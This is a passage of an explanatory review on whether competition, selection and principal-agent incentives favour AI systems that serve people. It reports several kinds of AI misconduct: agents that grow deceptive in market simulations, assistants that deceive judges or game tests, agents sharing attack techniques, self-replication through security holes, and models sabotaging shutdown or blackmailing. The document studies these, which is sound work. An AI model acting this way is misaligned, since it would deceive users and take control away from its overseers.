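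Lewis-Sandy had a computer check much of the mathematics, but the model has not been fitted to any real market. Westly is deliberately extreme because it never changes its behaviour when it loses users, whereas a real company would. The tipping point is still useful for thinking about markets where a safer product starts with few customers. If one large employer or hospital chain switched all its staff at once, the product might pass a threshold that would take years to reach through individual buyers.

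### Judging providers, holding them to their word, and telling them apart

The optimistic results all depend on users being able to judge what they get. Collina and colleagues' user can work out how much each provider would benefit her, and the villagers eventually recognise when a wish was not really granted. People often lack this ability when they ask for expert advice. The guarantee for a user who picks one provider still holds in a weaker form if her mistakes are small. If she misjudges each provider by at most *m* points, an honest newcomer can still win her over whenever her current provider falls short by more than 2*m*. Her loss in equilibrium is at most 2*m* or 2ε, whichever is larger. With the doctor's ten-point scale and errors of up to 1 point, she might lose 2 points. If her errors can reach 5 points, she might lose 10, so the guarantee no longer protects her.

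Independent evaluators could reduce these errors, but not if the provider changes the product afterwards. Collina and colleagues assume that providers commit to a conversation rule, and justify this by the cost of training. Yet OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. A provider could be candid while a hospital evaluates its assistant, then favour a sponsor's drugs after the contract is signed. The hospital could insist on a fixed version, but it would miss later improvements. Collina and colleagues accept that their assumption may fit less well as AI agents remember more and adapt over time.

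Simulations give some reason for concern that competing agents will learn to deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents built on six language models competed for bids in 50 scenarios and revised their strategies as they went. They became more deceptive and increasingly made excuses for it. How agents adapt may depend heavily on what the market rewards. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents developed different behaviour when the market rewarded accuracy than when it rewarded short answers.

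How much providers' biases differ depends on the subject. Rivalry probably works best against political bias, because owners with opposing politics have reason to expose each other's slant. It looks much less effective against sycophancy, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured the user's side. Companies also train their models in similar ways and may all want more frequent use, higher spending and less legal liability. A buyer who asks three assistants whether to upgrade to a premium plan could get the same bad advice from all of them.

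Collina and colleagues suggest that an auditor could check a whole market for alignment, rather than one model at a time, by looking for questions on which all the leading assistants err in the same direction. Adding another assistant helps on those questions only if its provider's interests differ from the others', or if users can recognise better advice and will switch to get it.

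## Whether selection favours AI systems that serve people

The models of rivalry assume that providers calculate how to win users over. The third premise, that what wins approval spreads and what loses it disappears, does not require this. A market could fill with helpful AI systems even if nobody planned to help anyone, as long as the unhelpful ones kept dropping out. Economists have long reasoned this way about firms.

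### Firms that behave as if they maximised profit

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that managers can't maximise profit in any strict sense, because they don't know in advance what each decision will earn. The market still produces some order, because firms that make money survive and others imitate them. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the cars still moving will be, even though no driver chose the road for a good reason.

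Milton Friedman took the idea further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He gave the example of an expert billiard player who shoots as if working out the angles with equations, but who couldn't write one down. Friedman thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that fell far short of doing so would not last, whatever their owners intended.

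If unhelpful chatbots lose customers and developers copy the helpful ones, the chatbots that remain will behave as if they aimed to help, whether or not they care about their users.

Alchian makes a weaker claim than Friedman does. A firm survives by making some profit, not the highest possible profit, so mediocre firms last as long as their rivals are no better. If every tax assistant on sale makes the same mistake about home offices, none of them will be driven out of the market by it. Selection also needs many competitors and enough time for some to fail. Hundreds of cafés may open and close in a city over a decade, but only a few companies sell leading chatbots, and a company with patient investors can lose money for years. Much of the selection in AI therefore happens inside companies, where developers decide which version of a model to release and training discards thousands of unpopular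 answers.

A system that aims to please people can have the same record as one that survived only because it happened to please them. Suppose students have given two recipe assistants equally good ratings for three years. The first finds out what each cook needs, while the second always suggests dishes with five ingredients, which suit small kitchens and small budgets. When a care home starts using both, the first asks about allergies, but the second suggests a five-ingredient dish that contains peanuts.

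Aiming to please can also go wrong. Suppose a third assistant has the same record because it pursues good ratings. In the care home, it discovers that the staff give five stars whenever it tells them their menus already meet the nutrition rules, so it tells them that every week. Unlike the second assistant, it adapts, but to the wrong thing. Friedman could ignore such differences because he only wanted to predict how firms behave in ordinary conditions. A buyer who wants to use an AI system for something new can't ignore them, and can't tell from the system's past popularity which kind it is.

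### Selfish machines or bred dogs

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks accepts that competition selects AI systems but expects it to select the wrong ones. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, sets out his 2023 argument and replies to it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since there are many of them, some win more users than others, and developers carry over features from the successful ones.

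Hendrycks then argues that competition will push companies and governments to hand more decisions to AI and to adopt whichever agents are most effective. He expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. For example, a manufacturer whose purchasing agent never bluffs might lose contracts to a rival whose agent does. Over time the surviving systems would be "selfish", meaning that they would act to survive and spread regardless of what people want.

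Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders favoured meek, obedient dogs and killed or refused to breed those that attacked people, which produced animals that are close to the opposite of selfish. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce, but people do choose which AI systems to develop. People built GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Engineers also redesign systems in large steps, with some idea of what each change will do, and borrow freely from competitors, whereas natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes.

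The analogy doesn't imply that AI systems will be safe. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies. In Boudry and Friederich's view, the outcome depends on what the breeders want. This leaves the third premise unsettled, because the outcome then depends on which traits customers, companies and regulators select for, and on whether they can detect those traits.

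Boudry and Friederich's best evidence that competitive markets can select for safety comes from aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich also credit regulation, and a plane crash is much easier to notice than the harm done by a chatbot that gives slightly bad financial advice to a million people.

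Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in more ways than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand much less about its inner workings. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. That is true, but those farmers sometimes got results they hadn't selected for, such as the potato varieties, mentioned by Boudry and Friederich themselves, that turned out to be poisonous.

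Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might work out what its breeder is looking for and behave well only during tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness, so the hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a reasonable objection to a theory about origins, but it is less reassuring to a buyer, because if an accident of training produces the trait and the tests miss it, developers may go on copying it along with the rest of the model.

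### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They warned about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguished *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls.

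Boudry's reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, explains that both kinds of selection already exist in computing. In Tierra, an artificial world inside a computer, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception evolved there without anyone designing them, though the programs stay confined to the experiment. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry considers them breeding, because people chose the programming problems that determine which agents have descendants.

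Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Farmers selected for the colour of a coat or the taste of milk, which made no difference to their control over the animal. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that gives people control over other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board, so this is weak evidence about whether people can control an AI agent that can send emails and spend money.

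They also point out that many different parties select AI systems. A company may favour docile models, but a social media platform may then pick the version that keeps people scrolling, and a criminal may pick the one that evades filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and the breeders' varied aims make it less likely that all AI systems will turn out the same. If a platform spreads an addictive AI system, the harm comes from people who want profit, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

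That answer is a poor one for the market argument, though it may be a good one about evolution. Companies designed cigarettes, competed to sell them and dropped the brands that customers didn't like, and the brands that survived killed many of their buyers. Boudry also describes today's AI systems as annoyingly sycophantic, and counts this as a sign that people have domesticated them. Human control over reproduction rules out one way for selection to go wrong, but people can still select a product that harms them.

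Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduce in the wild would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues compare trying to remove them to treating an infection with antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry expects something more like the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won and which has not been catastrophic. He still supports a ban on self-replicating agents. Customers would have little influence over such systems, because refusing to buy a program doesn't remove the copies it has made of itself on stolen computers.

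After Boudry put a shorter version of his case to the journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under full human control can go wrong. Breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Once customers give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily. Customers might then select against it, but only after the damage is done and only if they can trace it to the system.

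Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and one in which they did so by exploiting security holes. They don't regard this as evolution yet, but think it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. It is hard to say how close that move is, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for an assessment that regulators could use to determine when a system is evolvable enough to need controls on its replication.

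### Machines that build machines

Prices might provide some of the selection that a breeder would. If buyers pay less for AI systems that serve people badly, firms have a reason to make fewer of them. Ely and Szentes (2024) tested this in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, using a model where AI helps to produce more AI.

The actors are firms that want profit, consumers who want goods, and machines. Each machine consists of hardware and an AI program, and wears out after one period. A firm decides how much electricity to give its machine, and the program determines how the output is used. Each program has a number *h*. It uses the first *h* units of output to build new machines, copies its own code onto them, and turns the rest into consumer goods. The ideal value is *h* = 1, because each machine then replaces itself and everything else goes to consumers. If a machine produces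 3 units, a program with *h* = 1 supplies 2 units of goods. A program with *h* = 1.5, perhaps the result of a copying error, supplies only 1.5 units but leaves 1.5 times as many descendants.

The outcome depends on how much buyers know about the code. If they can read it perfectly, the market can keep such programs rare. In the stable outcome, machines with *h* above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that owns one would lose money by using electricity to build machines it can't sell, so it cuts the power, and the program spreads no faster than the ideal one. Transparency doesn't guarantee this, because buyers also have to act on what they know. Ely and Szentes also found an efficient outcome in which all machines sell at the same price and the self-promoting programs spread.

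If buyers know nothing about the code, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, so programs with a higher *h* multiply. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only machines and people get no goods. Firms can unplug any machine, but this doesn't prevent the outcome because they can't tell which ones to unplug.

The intermediate case is the most realistic. Buyers see a signal equal to the number of machines that the seller's machine built, plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. An ideal machine can therefore produce any signal up to 1 + *a*, and buyers have grounds for suspicion only above that. In the worst case for a self-promoting program, buyers destroy all the offspring of any machine with a suspicious signal. It still grows by a factor of at least

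*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

per generation, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. Ely and Szentes showed that this factor exceeds 1 for values of *h* slightly above 1, however accurate the signal is, as long as it isn't perfect.

For example, let *a* be 0.1, and let errors become steadily less likely towards the ends of the range. A greedy program with *h* = 1.1 is detected half the time, so it grows by a factor of only 0.55 and dies out. A program with *h* = 1.01 is detected 0.5% of the time and grows by a factor of about 1.005. Monitoring therefore removes the greediest programs but lets slightly greedy ones through. According to the theorem, the only stable outcome is again the one in which people get nothing.

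The theorem identifies which outcomes are stable but not how quickly the economy reaches them. In the example, the program with *h* = 1.01 needs about 140 generations to double its numbers relative to the ideal machines. If the signal were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading program would need about 14,000. The proof also relies on large errors being rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a program with *h* = 1.01 would be exposed 5% of the time, and would die out if buyers destroyed every suspicious machine. No one in the model can repair a faulty program, whereas real developers can retrain theirs. Better monitoring could therefore greatly slow the spread of faulty programs, which helps if developers use the extra time to retrain them.

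### Farms that share their beer

Ely and Szentes let people control the electricity. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes all human control and asks whether AI agents could keep each other aligned. The agents run farms, half of which grow barley and half hops, and each farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each agent decides whether to accept a trading partner, then how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Existing farms acquire new ones in proportion to what they invest, and each new farm inherits the rules of the farm that acquired it.

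Sending beer to people therefore slows a farm's growth. If half the farms send half their beer to people and the other half send none, the farms that serve people get only one in every three new farms. People don't pay for the beer in this game. If they did, and farms used the money to expand, serving people would help a farm grow. So the game describes an economy whose AI agents no longer need human customers.

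Without paying customers, a selfish farm is under pressure only from other farms that refuse to trade with it. A rule to trade only with farms that share soon fails. A farm loses nothing if it stops checking its partners, and once enough farms have stopped, selfish ones find partners again. A rule to trade only with farms that check has the same problem, because nobody checks whether farms follow the new rule. Chassang found that a rule which refers to itself can work. Farms that follow it trade only with farms whose rules are as strict as their own, including this one, so a farm that relaxes any of its rules loses all its partners. In a population so large that chance has no effect, these strict farms resist any small, one-off invasion.

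They do badly in any finite population whose rules keep changing at random, because chance can eventually make enough farms selfish to tip the balance. Let *s* be the share of beer that strict farms send to people and *u* the proportion of farms that are selfish. A selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests everything, so its average investment is *u*. A strict farm's average investment is (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*). If *s* is one half, selfish farms grow faster as soon as they exceed a third of the population, so there is a tipping point, as in the village with two genies. Strict farms have to make up more than two thirds to grow faster than selfish ones, which makes it much easier to lose a good population than to regain it. With *N* farms and very rare changes, the population spends a proportion

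(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1)]

of its time in the all-strict state. For ten farms that send half their beer to people, this is about 0.2%, and the proportion shrinks towards zero as the number of farms grows.

Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" farm, which shares beer and refuses selfish partners only when enough other farms do the same. When its own kind is scarce, it behaves like a selfish farm and survives. If the point at which it switches meets certain conditions, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state.

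Chassang also ran the game with real AI agents, all using OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with ten runs for each set of starting rules. The rules were in ordinary English. In every round, 40 farms changed hands, each farm had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of its rules from scratch, and every farm revised its rules based on its experience.

| Starting rules | Share of beer sent to people | Total beer sent to people | Trades completed |
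|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and refuse partners who don't | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Refusing partners who didn't share raised people's share of the beer and the amount they received. When farms also refused partners who weren't selective, the share rose again but the amount hardly changed, because the farms turned down so many trades that they brewed much less. The pragmatic farms did better on both measures, but they too sent less to people over time. With the other three sets of rules, the share had fallen to about 6% on average by the last 20 rounds. The farms rarely became purely selfish. Instead, their rule lists filled up with notes on seed yields and growth, while the promise to share weakened or gained conditions. Chassang made rules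 change and farms change hands unusually fast to keep the simulations cheap, so the results can't be used to predict how quickly real systems would drift.

The pragmatic rule can also make an AI system harder to judge. In bad times, a pragmatic farm in the mathematical model acts exactly like a selfish one, so an observer who sees only its behaviour can't tell whether it would ever share again. The farms avoid this problem because they can read each other's rules, but Chassang acknowledges that real agents may be harder to read. Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its model Claude, but outsiders may struggle to verify that Claude applies it in every decision.

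Ideas can spread among AI agents even when the agents don't copy themselves. Chassang finds an early example in the recent attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents exchanged attack techniques on a message board they had set up. One passed on a mistaken belief about how evaluators would score its task, and later agents adopted that belief. Another recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but continued because its peers were doing it, while a third judged it unethical and refused. Ideas spread on the board by persuading other agents, and customer approval played no part.

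### Who judges the winner

In the last of the three models, people regain control, but AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, April 2026) represents AI development as a tree. Each program proposes new programs, which may have little in common with it, and people decide how much computing power each program gets for its descendants. People may base this amount, called the program's *fitness*, on test results or on their impressions of the program.

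A program that does well today can still lose in the long run if it designs poor successors, and fitness need not rise over time. Harris proved that fitness approaches the highest value any program can reach if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever produces exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve what earlier programs achieved if later designs are worse.

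Selection then maximises everything that contributes to fitness. Suppose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the people who judge the programs. If some programs can come close to the maximum of both, the population ends up as useful and as deceptive as possible. This happens as long as deception adds something to fitness, even if it adds less than usefulness does.

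If AI systems have to trade usefulness off against deception, which system succeeds depends on how much deception the judge detects. Suppose two assistants summarise contracts, and each one's success is its usefulness plus the deception that the judge misses. Plain has a usefulness of 7 points and never deceives anyone. Showy has a usefulness of 5, but it also pretends to have checked clauses that it skipped, which would add 4 points if nobody noticed. Office workers who skim the summaries detect 10% of the deception, so Showy scores 8.6 with them and beats Plain. Lawyers who compare the summaries with the contracts detect 75%, so Showy scores only 6 with them and loses.

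| | Usefulness | Deception | Success when office workers judge | Success when lawyers judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Showy | 5 | 4 | 8.6 | 6 |

Suppose the two assistants start with equal numbers of copies and multiply in proportion to their success. After ten rounds, about 89% of the copies are Showy if the office workers judge, but only about 18% are if the lawyers do. The winner changes once the judge detects more than half of the deception.

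But a better judge isn't always enough to make Plain win. Suppose a third assistant is as useful as Plain and as deceptive as Showy. It scores 10.6 with the office workers and 8 with the lawyers, so it beats Plain with both groups. The lawyers ignore the deception they detect but don't punish it, so the deception they miss still raises the assistant's score. To make Plain win, they would have to deduct more than a third of a point for each point of deception they detect. The office workers would have to deduct more than 9 points because they detect so little, just as Becker's fines have to be large when inspectors catch few frauds. Customers who leave for good after one discovery impose a heavy penalty of this kind.

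Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. An AI system would then have no human judge to charm. Harris accepts that it may still learn to exploit flaws in the test. A programming agent might, for instance, write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. This would make its score misleading, but the test wouldn't specifically favour systems that are good at deceiving people, as El and Zou's training on audience votes could.

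### What would keep selection favourable

Each model relies on a different safeguard. An insurance company might use a thousand AI agents to settle claims, and each month replace the ten weakest with copies of the ten strongest. Harris's result implies that the company should rank the agents by whether an independent check finds their decisions correct, rather than by how satisfied managers or claimants are. Claimants might be satisfied only because an agent persuaded them that a low offer was generous.

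Ely and Szentes's result matters if the agents can also spend the company's computing budget on copies of themselves. The company would notice in its monthly accounts if an agent doubled its number of copies, but might miss one that made slightly too many every month. It could try to make its accounts more accurate, but it would probably do better to take the copying decision away from the agents. Boudry and Friederich consider this control over reproduction essential.

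Chassang's safeguard applies to agents outside the company's control, such as those of the garages and hospitals that bill it. The company's agents could refuse to deal with cheats, but this works only if they can identify them and enough other insurers also refuse. If most insurers keep paying, the strict company loses business and the cheats are barely affected.

Harris's safeguard is the hardest to reconcile with the market argument, in which customers' approval decides what survives, because it would replace human approval with objective tests wherever possible. Such tests exist for code, and perhaps for insurance claims, and a careful buyer can use them. The widower who talks to a chatbot about his late wife has no such test, so the only available judge is the person the chatbot is meant to please.

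## AI systems as hired agents

The fourth premise of the market argument is that an AI system does the work that earns its reward, including when nobody is watching. But a company that ranks its AI agents by results can't see how each one does its work. Economists have long studied the human version of this problem as the *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer or a client, hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose effort the principal can't fully observe. The principal needs a pay rule that makes it in the agent's interest to do good work.

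### A bonus for the bookkeeper

Suppose a restaurant owner knows that a supplier overcharged her by 3,000 dollars and hires a bookkeeper to find the proof among old invoices. A careful search succeeds 80% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. Being careful costs the bookkeeper effort worth 300 dollars. The owner sees whether the proof turns up but not how hard the bookkeeper looked. She learns little from a failure, because careful searches sometimes fail too.

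The bookkeeper's basic pay is the same either way, so it can be left out. If the owner could see effort, she would pay an extra 300 dollars for a careful search. Since she can't, she offers a bonus *b* for success. A careful search is worth 0.8*b* − 300 to the bookkeeper and a careless one 0.5*b*, so the bonus has to be at least 1,000 dollars. At that bonus, a careful bookkeeper collects 800 dollars on average for effort that cost 300. The other 500 is an *agency rent*, which is what a hired agent gains beyond its necessary pay because the employer can't see all it knows or does. If careful work succeeds with probability *p*, careless work succeeds with probability *q* and care costs *c*, the rent is *qc*/(*p* − *q*).

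The bonus is still worth paying, because it leaves the owner with 1,600 dollars on average, compared with 1,500 from a careless search and no bonus. But if careless searches succeeded 60% of the time, the bonus would have to be 1,500 dollars. Offering it would leave her with only 1,200 dollars on average, while a careless search with no bonus would leave her with 1,800. She would then offer no bonus and accept careless work. The bookkeeper would earn no rent, but the owner would be 300 dollars worse off than if she could see effort and pay for it.

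Monitoring reduces the rent. Suppose that in the original example a record of the search exposes carelessness half the time, and the owner withholds the bonus when it does. A bonus of about 545 dollars is then enough, and the rent falls from 500 dollars to about 136. AI systems can record every step they take, which should help, but somebody has to check the records. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper described by Clark (2026) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 447*, concludes that people's control over a largely automated economy will depend on how much of their ability they devote to monitoring and verifying what machines do.

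### Agency rents and monopoly rents

The bookkeeper earns a rent only because the owner can't take money back when a search fails. If the owner could charge 500 dollars in advance for the chance to earn the bonus, the bookkeeper would still search carefully and would on average earn just enough to make up for the effort. In the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the fixed part of the pay only divides the gains between the two sides, so a principal who can lower it freely doesn't have to leave the agent any rent.

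Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020). Dai pointed to a model in which effort is hidden but the agent earns no rent, and suspected that the supposed agency rent was really a *monopoly rent*, the extra profit a seller makes when it has too few competitors. Davidson replied that competition between firms removes monopoly rents, whereas competition between workers removes agency rents. Carlier replied separately that competition between agents would have to be close to perfect to eliminate agency rents.

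However, having more applicants doesn't automatically remove the bookkeeper's rent. If a rival offers to work for a bonus of 900 dollars, the owner should refuse, because a bookkeeper on that bonus would do better by being careless. Klein and Leffler's buyers refuse suspiciously cheap sellers for the same reason. Competition helps the owner if applicants can pay for the job in advance, or if one of them finds careful work easier. A bookkeeper whose effort costs only 60 dollars needs a bonus of 200 and earns a rent of 100. Carlier and Davidson think competition could be fiercer among AI systems than among people, because AI systems are easy to copy.

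Both rents could arise in an AI market. If only one provider's system can read the restaurant's old invoices, that provider can charge a high price until a rival enters the market. If the system skimps on the search, a rival system helps only when the owner can tell which one searches more carefully.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

The bookkeeper has only one task, but most jobs have several, and some of them are much easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

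Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were perfectly accurate. Without measurement error, the best reward for the measured task in their model is

α = *B₁* − *kB₂*,

where *B₁* and *B₂* are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If an extra hour on either task is worth 10 dollars and each hour of test preparation displaces 0.6 hours of other teaching, the school should pay 4 dollars an hour for test preparation, not 10. If the two tasks help each other, *k* is negative and the reward should be higher.

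In an extreme case, it is best to offer no reward for performance. Their example is a builder who renovates a home. The homeowner can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. For a fixed wage, the builder is willing to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how the time is divided. Suppose the value of a day's work is the hours spent on detail multiplied by the hours spent on speed. An even split gives 4 × 4 = 16. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder spend every hour on speed, so the value is zero even if the builder works twelve hours. Real builders rarely respond so completely to a bonus, but the example may help to explain why renovation contracts seldom include bonuses for finishing on time.

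Developers face the same choice when they train an AI system. A programming agent rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to write code that the next programmer can understand. Similarly, a system trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter them, because ratings measure how pleasant an answer is better than how sound it is. The market argument usually assumes that stronger incentives produce better service, but they may worsen the parts of the service that customers can't measure.

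Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest remedies other than weaker rewards. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A software company could use one AI system to write code quickly and a second, which is not rewarded for speed, to review it. Employers can also restrict outside activities, and Holmstrom and Milgrom found that they should do so most where the main work is hardest to measure. By that reasoning, an AI agent that writes strategy papers should have fewer permissions than one that solves equations.

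### Christiano's proxies and Hanson's rich child

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended the worry about measurable goals. A machine can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is quick to measure, but it can't learn that way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals, because it can try enormous numbers of strategies for reaching the measurable ones.

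Profit is one such goal. Companies that pursue it will deliver value to consumers for a while, but Christiano thought that pursuing profit would eventually mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". People would notice the early failures and fix the measures, until the system became too complex for them to understand. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they would in fact be getting richer for some time.

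Christiano's second worry bears more directly on the fourth premise. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would score well, because doing good work is a sensible way to gain influence. If people gave more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice would be their best strategy. They would do the rewarded work only as long as they needed the reward.

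The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this didn't fit what economists know about hired agents. Hanson found it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. In the bookkeeper's case, doubling every dollar amount doubles both the rent and the owner's gain. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when more of their actions are hidden, when results are noisier, when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are typically modest.

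Hanson gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse with more capable advisers, and Hanson suspected the child would do better. Anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue that it is.

Christiano answered in the comments that the models make the principal perfectly rational too. He argued that if the principal has limited understanding, the agent's greater intelligence should cause the same problems as hidden information. Hanson replied that only some information causes problems, mainly information about an agent's ability and effort, and that existing models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent don't show huge rents. Another commenter noted that a fully rational principal can always choose not to delegate, so the standard models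 can't represent delegation that leaves the principal worse off. The restaurant owner, for instance, is never worse off for offering a bonus. This weakens Hanson's evidence considerably, because the models rule out harm from delegation by assumption.

Christiano also changed the story of the child, who now suffers when the neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complicated for the child to follow, so the child has to hand over more and more decisions. Better advisers could thus benefit each ruler who hires them but reduce the influence of rulers in general.

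Stuart Armstrong took the example literally in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed the boy, who was probably murdered soon afterwards. The main administrator of the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed him after 36 days. Commenters objected that Armstrong had picked cases that ended badly. The relevant comparison is whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, and nobody in the discussion had the figures. Armstrong's examples do show that agents sometimes take everything, and that the modest losses in economists' models depend on courts and rivals that punish betrayal.

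### Can the agency models settle the dispute?

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economic research with this dispute in mind and consulted several economists. They concluded that the research provides little evidence for either side.

Their first reason is that much of what Christiano fears would happen outside the relationship between principal and agent. Christiano told them that the scenario doesn't require unusually large agency rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans would lose some of their share of influence over the future, even if they were better off in absolute terms. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to conflict. The model of the bookkeeper's bonus doesn't cover what happens if the bookkeeper saves up the rents and opens a rival restaurant.

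Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and found only two. The contract theorist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such models but mostly hadn't, because they didn't need them for the questions they were studying. A commenter noted that Carlier and Davidson hadn't described how they searched, so they may have missed some.

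Their third complaint is that the models are *brittle*, meaning that a small change in the assumptions can change the result. In the bookkeeper's case, when the success rate of careless work rises from 50% to 60%, the rent falls from 500 dollars to nothing and careful work disappears. Carlier and Davidson quote a textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says that economists can prove very few general results about the best contract. They therefore expect no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

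Hanson responded that one can call any theory brittle and limited, and that Carlier and Davidson had overstated the original claim, which was only about who should have to make the argument. He is right that sensitivity to assumptions is no reason to ignore a theory. But Carlier and Davidson also identified particular assumptions that may fail for AI, and a reply has to address each one.

Christiano's forecast has little direct evidence behind it either. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on a draft of the review, pointed out that people have relied on more and more measurable proxies since the industrial revolution and pursued them ever harder, yet life has kept getting better. For the forecast to hold, AI systems would have to improve at exploiting these proxies faster than people, with whatever AI help they can trust, improve at fixing them.

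### Enforcement, unknown options and collusion

Agency models usually assume that a court will enforce any lawful contract perfectly. Carlier and Davidson consider this reasonable as long as AI systems are about as smart as people, or if powerful AI systems help with enforcement. They add that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. A commenter doubted this, because people might keep using the systems if the losses were small compared with the benefits, or if the systems hid the losses.

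Most businesses contract with the provider, which a court can fine, but nobody sues the AI system itself. People control the system through its training and by being able to switch it off, so enforcement depends on both working. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests of 2025 models can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they show that an employer can't assume it will be able to dismiss an AI system by switching it off.

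The models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson the example of a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and thinks the only way to do it is to capture and store the gas. If a chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, the agent could earn the reward by using it. Garrett said this follows so directly from the assumptions that economists have given such cases little attention, so the lack of research isn't evidence that they are rare. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has said that simple terms in a system's objective can easily rule out harmful actions, but no agency model could be used to check whether his list of terms was complete.

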